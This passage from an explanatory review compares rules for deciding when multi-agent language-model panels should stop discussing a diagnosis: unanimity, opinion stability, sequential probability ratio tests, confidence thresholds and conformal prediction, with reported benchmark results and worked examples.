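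These rules are easy to set up because they need no labeled cases. But agents can agree on a wrong answer, and *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do. Three agents, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, answered alone and then consulted for three rounds. The main test used 4,158 questions in eight subjects, including health, from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each. None of the questions concerned a real patient.

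With a rule of stopping at unanimity, discussions averaged between 1.36 and 1.81 rounds, depending on the subject, counting the independent answers as round 1. So a typical discussion ended before any exchange or after just one. Of the answers accepted under this rule before the last round, 94.9% were right in mathematics, 84.8% in health and 67.9% in law.

The next table shows how often the agents were unanimously wrong after the last round, with separate results for questions on which they agreed and disagreed before reading each other's work. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

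| Subject | Disagreed at first, ended unanimously wrong | Agreed at first, ended unanimously wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34.8% | 16.6% | 29.4% |
| Psychology | 33.3% | 9.5% | 17.0% |
| Health | 31.7% | 8.0% | 16.4% |
| Economics | 25.9% | 5.2% | 11.8% |
| Engineering | 24.0% | 4.6% | 17.1% |
| Chemistry | 19.1% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| Physics | 16.0% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 1.0% | 5.2% |
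| All eight | 23.9% | 5.3% | 14.1% |

Agreement before any exchange was a much better sign of a correct diagnosis than agreement afterward. This is partly because agents disagree more on hard questions, but independent agreement is also stronger evidence. A rule that stops at unanimity treats both kinds of agreement the same, so a system should record when its agents came to agree.

Agreement after a discussion is also too common to identify the risky patients. In *AI Consilium*, at least one role objected to 1,836 of the 3,040 reports at the first review, and 1,770 of those (96.4%) ended in unanimous acceptance. Some objectors may have had good reason to change their votes, because the moderator had revised the report between votes. But nearly every report ended in agreement, so a clinician would learn very little from knowing only that the roles had agreed.

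### Do longer discussions end worse?

*AI Consilium* also compared the quality of the final reports with the number of review rounds. A language model graded each report from 0 to 3 on eight criteria.

| Rounds completed | Reports | Average grade | Graded below 2 | Complexity of the case (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,214 | 2.525 | 5.1% | 2.148 |
| 2 | 1,377 | 2.419 | 8.9% | 2.131 |
| 3 or more | 449 | 2.438 | 7.3% | 2.158 |

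Reports that went through more rounds were slightly worse, but when a panel stops at agreement, mostly harder cases reach the later rounds. Suppose 80 easy patients need one round each, and the panel is right about 72 of them (90%). Another 20 patients are harder, and the panel is right about eight of them after one round and ten after three. The extra rounds raise the number of correct diagnoses, yet accuracy is 90% for short discussions and 50% for long ones.

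In this benchmark, the judge model rated the cases as about equally complex whatever the number of rounds, so visible difficulty doesn't explain why one-round reports got higher grades. The choice of model explains some of the difference, since GPT-5.6-Sol, whose panels usually agreed at the first review, also had the highest grades. If the number of rounds made no difference within a model, a rough estimate from each model's published averages would put one-round reports about 0.03 points ahead of the rest. The actual lead was 0.10 points. The remainder could come from cases that were hard for a particular model but that the judge didn't rate as more complex, or from discussion making the reports worse.

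### Stopping when opinions no longer move

A stability rule ends a discussion when the agents' answers stop changing, even if the agents still disagree. Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed such a rule, adaptive stability detection, for panels of language models that act as judges. Wang and colleagues object that stability-based stopping can detect agreement but not whether the agreed answer is correct.

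The clearest clinical example is MACI, which Chang and Chang (2025) describe in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*. Two agents each give a probability for every diagnosis they consider. After each round, a moderator uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when the agents have no diagnosis in common. The moderator also calculates how much less uncertain the agents' combined probabilities have become.

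It then compares each improvement with what was left to gain:

progress = fall in disagreement ÷ disagreement before the round

If disagreement falls from 0.40 to 0.38, progress is 5%. The actual formula averages over several rounds, and a similar one measures progress in reducing uncertainty. The discussion stops when both kinds of progress have stayed below preset limits for a set number of rounds, the evidence that the agents cite is good enough, and they cite enough of the same evidence.

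Chang and Chang tested MACI on 1,500 cases from a public dataset. Each case listed current symptoms, with no laboratory results or medical history. MACI averaged 2.7 rounds, counting the agents' first answers as round 1, and its leading diagnosis was right in 77.8% of cases. A majority vote over 20 answers was right in 73.9% and used five times as many tokens as MACI. A debate in which the agents stayed equally argumentative throughout was right in 74.1% and took 3.3 rounds.

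This looks like a good result for consultation, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the stopping rule, because the main tests don't include a version of MACI with a different one. MACI also filters out weak evidence, gives more weight to the agent with better arguments, and changes how argumentative the agents are. Removing any one of these three features lowered its score by 3.0 to 6.0 points.

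The instructions also make stability harder to interpret. MACI first tells its agents to challenge each other aggressively and later to build on their agreements. Disagreement should fall after that, whether or not any agent has made a better argument.

One of the printed cases was a patient with dengue fever. GPT-4o gave dengue a probability of 60% from the start, while Gemini 1.5 Pro at first named only broad categories such as viral infection. Disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then to 0.02, and the discussion ended with dengue in the lead at 60%. But disagreement was still falling fast in the last round, so the discussion seems to have stopped when the models nearly agreed rather than when disagreement levelled off.

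In the other case, the patient had hepatitis C. Disagreement fell from 0.22 to 0.03 by round 4. By round 3, the agents were giving hepatitis C about 35%, hepatitis B 25% to 30% and cirrhosis 20%, and these figures hardly changed afterward. More discussion would probably have been useless, but the leading diagnosis, at 35%, was still far from certain. MACI ended by recommending blood tests for the hepatitis viruses and an ultrasound scan, which could tell these diagnoses apart. A stability rule is most useful when it leads to tests like these instead of another round.

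Agents can also keep agreeing on a wrong answer however long the discussion runs. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had two agents, initially assigned opposite positions, debate whether a passage supported the answer to a question. The task isn't clinical, but few other studies continue discussions after the agents agree. The researchers took 651 cases in which the agents agreed after one round and ran the debate for four more rounds.

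| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in agreement | 651 | 628 | 626 | 626 | 625 |
| Wrong agreement | 5.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

About 96% of the agreements lasted to the end, and about one in 20 was wrong. Ban and colleagues conclude that going beyond two rounds risks adding wrong agreements. The rise in wrong agreements from 3.9% to 5.1% amounts to only about seven cases, so it may be noise. More clearly, the extra rounds did not reduce the errors. If the agents have settled on a wrong answer by round 2, a rule that waits until round 5 to confirm their agreement will accept the same answer later.

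### Adding up the evidence for convergence

A single round's signal can mislead, so a panel might combine the signals from several rounds. A standard statistical tool for this is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed to decide when enough data have been collected. Morandi (2026) applies it to consultation in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*.

After each round, a judge model reads the agents' positions and gives a consensus score between 0 and 1. The test compares two explanations of the score: either the agents have converged, or they haven't. Earlier discussions show how common each score is in each situation. The likelihood ratio is

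likelihood ratio = how common this score is after convergence ÷ how common it is without convergence

The test multiplies the ratios from successive rounds. (Morandi adds up their logarithms, which comes to the same thing.) Two thresholds follow from the error rates that the developer will accept. If α is the acceptable chance of declaring convergence when there is none, and β is the acceptable chance of missing it, the rules are:

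- Stop and declare convergence when the product reaches (1 − β) / α.
- Stop and declare that the agents aren't converging when the product falls to β / (1 − α).
- Otherwise, run another round, up to a fixed maximum.

With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. In one of Morandi's illustrative settings, a score of 0.85 is about 111 times as common after convergence as without it, so the panel stops at once. It also stops at a score of 0.20, where the ratio is about 1/51. A score of 0.70 gives a ratio of only 8.5, between the thresholds, so the panel runs another round. If the next score is 0.65, with a ratio of 4.5, the two ratios multiply to about 38, above 19, and the panel stops.

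The test limits the two error rates to about 5% if the rounds' scores are independent and follow the assumed distributions. The scores won't be independent in practice, because agents carry their opinions from one round to the next. In a simulation, strong correlation between rounds raised the error rates from under 2% to about 7%, which isn't disastrous.

The meaning of "converged" is a bigger problem. If a developer sets up the test with discussions that did and didn't end in agreement, the test is guaranteed only to rarely mistake disagreement for agreement, whether or not the diagnosis is right. For the guarantee to cover the diagnosis, the developer has to compare discussions that ended in right and wrong answers, which requires labeled cases, and the consensus score has to differ between the two groups.

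Morandi did this with 40 labeled questions from each of two non-clinical benchmarks, then tested the rule on about 200 others from each. The benchmarks were GSM8K, which consists of school-level arithmetic problems, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
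|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Majority vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.1 |
| MMLU | Majority vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 32 |

On MMLU, the test ran to the limit of eight rounds without reaching a decision on 99.5% of questions, because the judge's scores were nearly the same whether the panel was right (0.93 on average) or wrong (0.95). On GSM8K, the test stopped almost immediately. The number of calls suggests that the agents answered independently in round 1, which would mean they hardly ever consulted each other.

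Morandi sees the MMLU result as a useful warning that the consensus score carries no information about correctness. That seems right, and a developer can check this on the calibration cases before paying for long discussions. But no method was significantly more accurate than the three-call vote on either benchmark, so the cheapest option here would have been to use that vote and skip the discussion.

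At these accuracies, a calibration set of 40 questions would contain only two or three wrong answers on MMLU and perhaps one on GSM8K, so the assumed pattern of scores for wrong answers rests on very few questions. A hospital with an accurate panel would need hundreds of past patients with known diagnoses to learn what scores the panel's wrong answers tend to get.

### Using the agents' stated confidence

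A system can also stop when its agents' stated confidence is high enough. In *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026), each round is a question to a simulated patient, and questioning ends when a diagnosis reaches 95% confidence or after 20 turns. In the full system, ten physician agents propose diagnoses and a senior agent selects from them. If a group like this overstates its confidence, it will reach 95% sooner and diagnose from a less complete patient history.

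Consultation can cause the same problem even when the agents have no patient to question. In the kidney study, the exchange left Phi-4 highly confident in most of the cases it got wrong, so a rule to stop at high confidence would have accepted most of its wrong answers.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from the same stated probabilities but checks them against past cases with known diagnoses. These cases show how low a probability the panel sometimes gives the right diagnosis. The method then keeps every diagnosis for the new patient whose probability is at least that high.

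Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and will accept leaving out the right one 10% of the time. The method has four steps:

1. The panel discusses each past patient for a fixed number of rounds. Each agent gives a probability for every diagnosis, and the system averages them.
2. For each patient, the system notes the average probability of the correct diagnosis and calculates the score 1 − probability. A high score means that the panel thought the truth unlikely.
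3. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 99 and α is 0.10, so this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

Step 3 works because, if the new patient is like the past ones, the new score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible positions in the ranking. Only 10 of those positions are above the 90th smallest old score, so the right diagnosis stays in the set at least 90% of the time, even if the agents are badly overconfident.

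Suppose the new patient is short of breath, and the panel gives pneumonia 62%, a clot in the lung 27% and heart failure 11%. Two diagnoses reach the 20% threshold, so the panel consults again. Its probabilities are now 81%, 12% and 7%. If the threshold for that round is also 20%, only pneumonia is left and the panel stops. If more than one diagnosis remained after the last round, the panel would send the patient to a clinician with the short list. It would also refer the patient if no diagnosis reached the threshold.

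Wang and colleagues used half of their questions to set a separate threshold for each round and tested the method on the other half. The sets contained the right answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time, close to the 95% target. The method gives no single answer when more than one option remains in the set. After the last round, this happened for 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones.

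The results for health were less encouraging. The method caught 59 of the 67 unanimous wrong answers, but it also held back 232 of the 335 right ones. A clinician would have to review about five questions for each error caught. The panel could act alone on only about a third of all health questions with a tolerance of 5%, and on 72% with a tolerance of 10%.

The change in thresholds may explain this. The method kept every option to which the agents gave at least the threshold probability, and the health threshold fell from 3% before any exchange to 0.8% after three rounds. The agents had become so confident in wrong answers that they sometimes gave the right one less than 1%, so the method had to keep almost every option to avoid losing it. The average set grew from 3.73 options to 4.13, but at the 10% tolerance it shrank from 1.71 to 1.38. Discussion therefore narrowed the options on easier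 questions but made the agents' probabilities less useful on the questions they got badly wrong.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it may not hold for those left with a single diagnosis. Suppose a panel handles 1,000 patients with a target of 95%, and 400 of them end up with one diagnosis each. All 50 permitted misses could be among those 400, and then 12.5% of the panel's unsupervised diagnoses would be wrong.

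The guarantee also holds only for a round chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues don't claim that it holds for a panel that stops as soon as one answer is left, which gets several chances to be left with a wrong one. With the 10% tolerance, when health questions came down to a single answer before any exchange, that answer was right for 191 of 206 questions (93%). It was right for 37 of the 42 that came down to one answer after one round (88%), 27 of 34 after two rounds (79%), and 10 of 14 after three (71%). The later questions were probably harder, so this doesn't show that discussion made the answers worse. But a clinician should trust a single answer less if the panel took three rounds to reach it.

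New patients also have to resemble the calibration patients. They may not if a hospital moves the system to another ward, a new disease arrives, or doctors start sending the panel only their difficult cases. Replacing one of the models also breaks the guarantee, because the thresholds were calibrated on the old panel.

Much simpler rules did about as well at catching errors. One accepts the leading answer only when its average probability is at least 95%. It caught 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and held back 26.8% of the right ones, compared with 81.9% and 31.9% for the conformal method. A hospital that wants only a signal to call a clinician could start with a rule like this. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and its list of remaining diagnoses. The list adds nothing for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will develop kidney injury, because a list with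 both answers means only that the panel is unsure.

The clinician may also benefit from the agents' arguments. When the agents in the study by Ban and colleagues still disagreed after two rounds, the case went to paid online workers. The workers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages) was 92.0% when they saw the agents' arguments and 87.3% when they didn't. Clinicians who read a panel's arguments about a patient might gain as much, or a persuasive but wrong argument might mislead them. We can't tell which from this study.

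### Deciding whether to consult at all

The same method can run before the consultation. In *ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a main agent answers a multiple-choice medical question and gives a probability for each option. If the conformal set contains only one option, the system returns it as the answer. Otherwise the system recruits specialist agents, each of which looks up evidence in a medical manual and writes a report, and the main agent then makes the final choice. The specialists don't debate, so this is closer to collecting written opinions than to a consultation round.

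The table shows results on the licensing exam questions in MedQA, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model.

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 65.7% | 6.7 |
| Specialists for every question | 76.5% | 193.3 |
| Specialists when a simple confidence threshold called for them | 67.8% | 109.9 |
| Specialists when the conformal set had several options | 75.7% | 65.7 |

The conformal check cut the time by two-thirds and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, far less than the margin of error of about three points on each score. The times suggest it called the specialists for roughly a third of the questions. With GPT-4o, the system took 9.1 seconds per question, while the four multi-agent frameworks it was compared with took 25 to 70.

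The simple threshold did much worse here than in the study by Wang and colleagues. It took more time than the conformal check and gained only about two points over a single agent, so it seems to have triggered consultation on the wrong questions. How well a simple threshold works probably depends on the model's stated confidence and where the developer sets the cut-off.

The standard guarantee for a conformal check doesn't strictly apply to the one Zhao and colleagues use, although they present it as statistically rigorous. They choose the calibration questions separately for each new question, taking the most similar ones from their collection, whereas the proof assumes that the choice doesn't depend on the new question. Using similar questions may still give a more relevant threshold. The savings in time don't depend on the guarantee, and a hospital could check them on its own past cases.

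The table compares the rules. "Labeled cases" are cases with a known correct answer.

| Signal for stopping | Labeled cases needed | What is guaranteed | Tested on clinical cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough agents agree | None | Nothing about correctness | Yes, on hospital notes and on published cases in *AI Consilium* |
| A moderator sees nothing left to change | None | Nothing about correctness | Yes, in *AI Consilium* |
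| Probabilities stop moving (MACI) | Some, to set the limits | The discussion will end, under a simplified model of the agents | On symptom lists only, by Chang and Chang |
| Consensus scores pass a threshold in Wald's test | Yes, if the test is to say anything about correctness | Limits on two error rates, if the scores behave as assumed | No |
| Stated confidence reaches 95% | Some, to choose the threshold | Nothing | With simulated patients, by Sanghvi and colleagues |
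| Conformal set after a fixed number of rounds | Yes | The set contains the right answer at the chosen rate, on average over similar cases | On exam questions only, including health |
| First round with one answer left in the set | Yes | Nothing | On exam questions only, including health |
| One answer left before any consultation | Yes, similar to each new case | Not strictly covered by the standard proof | On medical exam questions only, by Zhao and colleagues |
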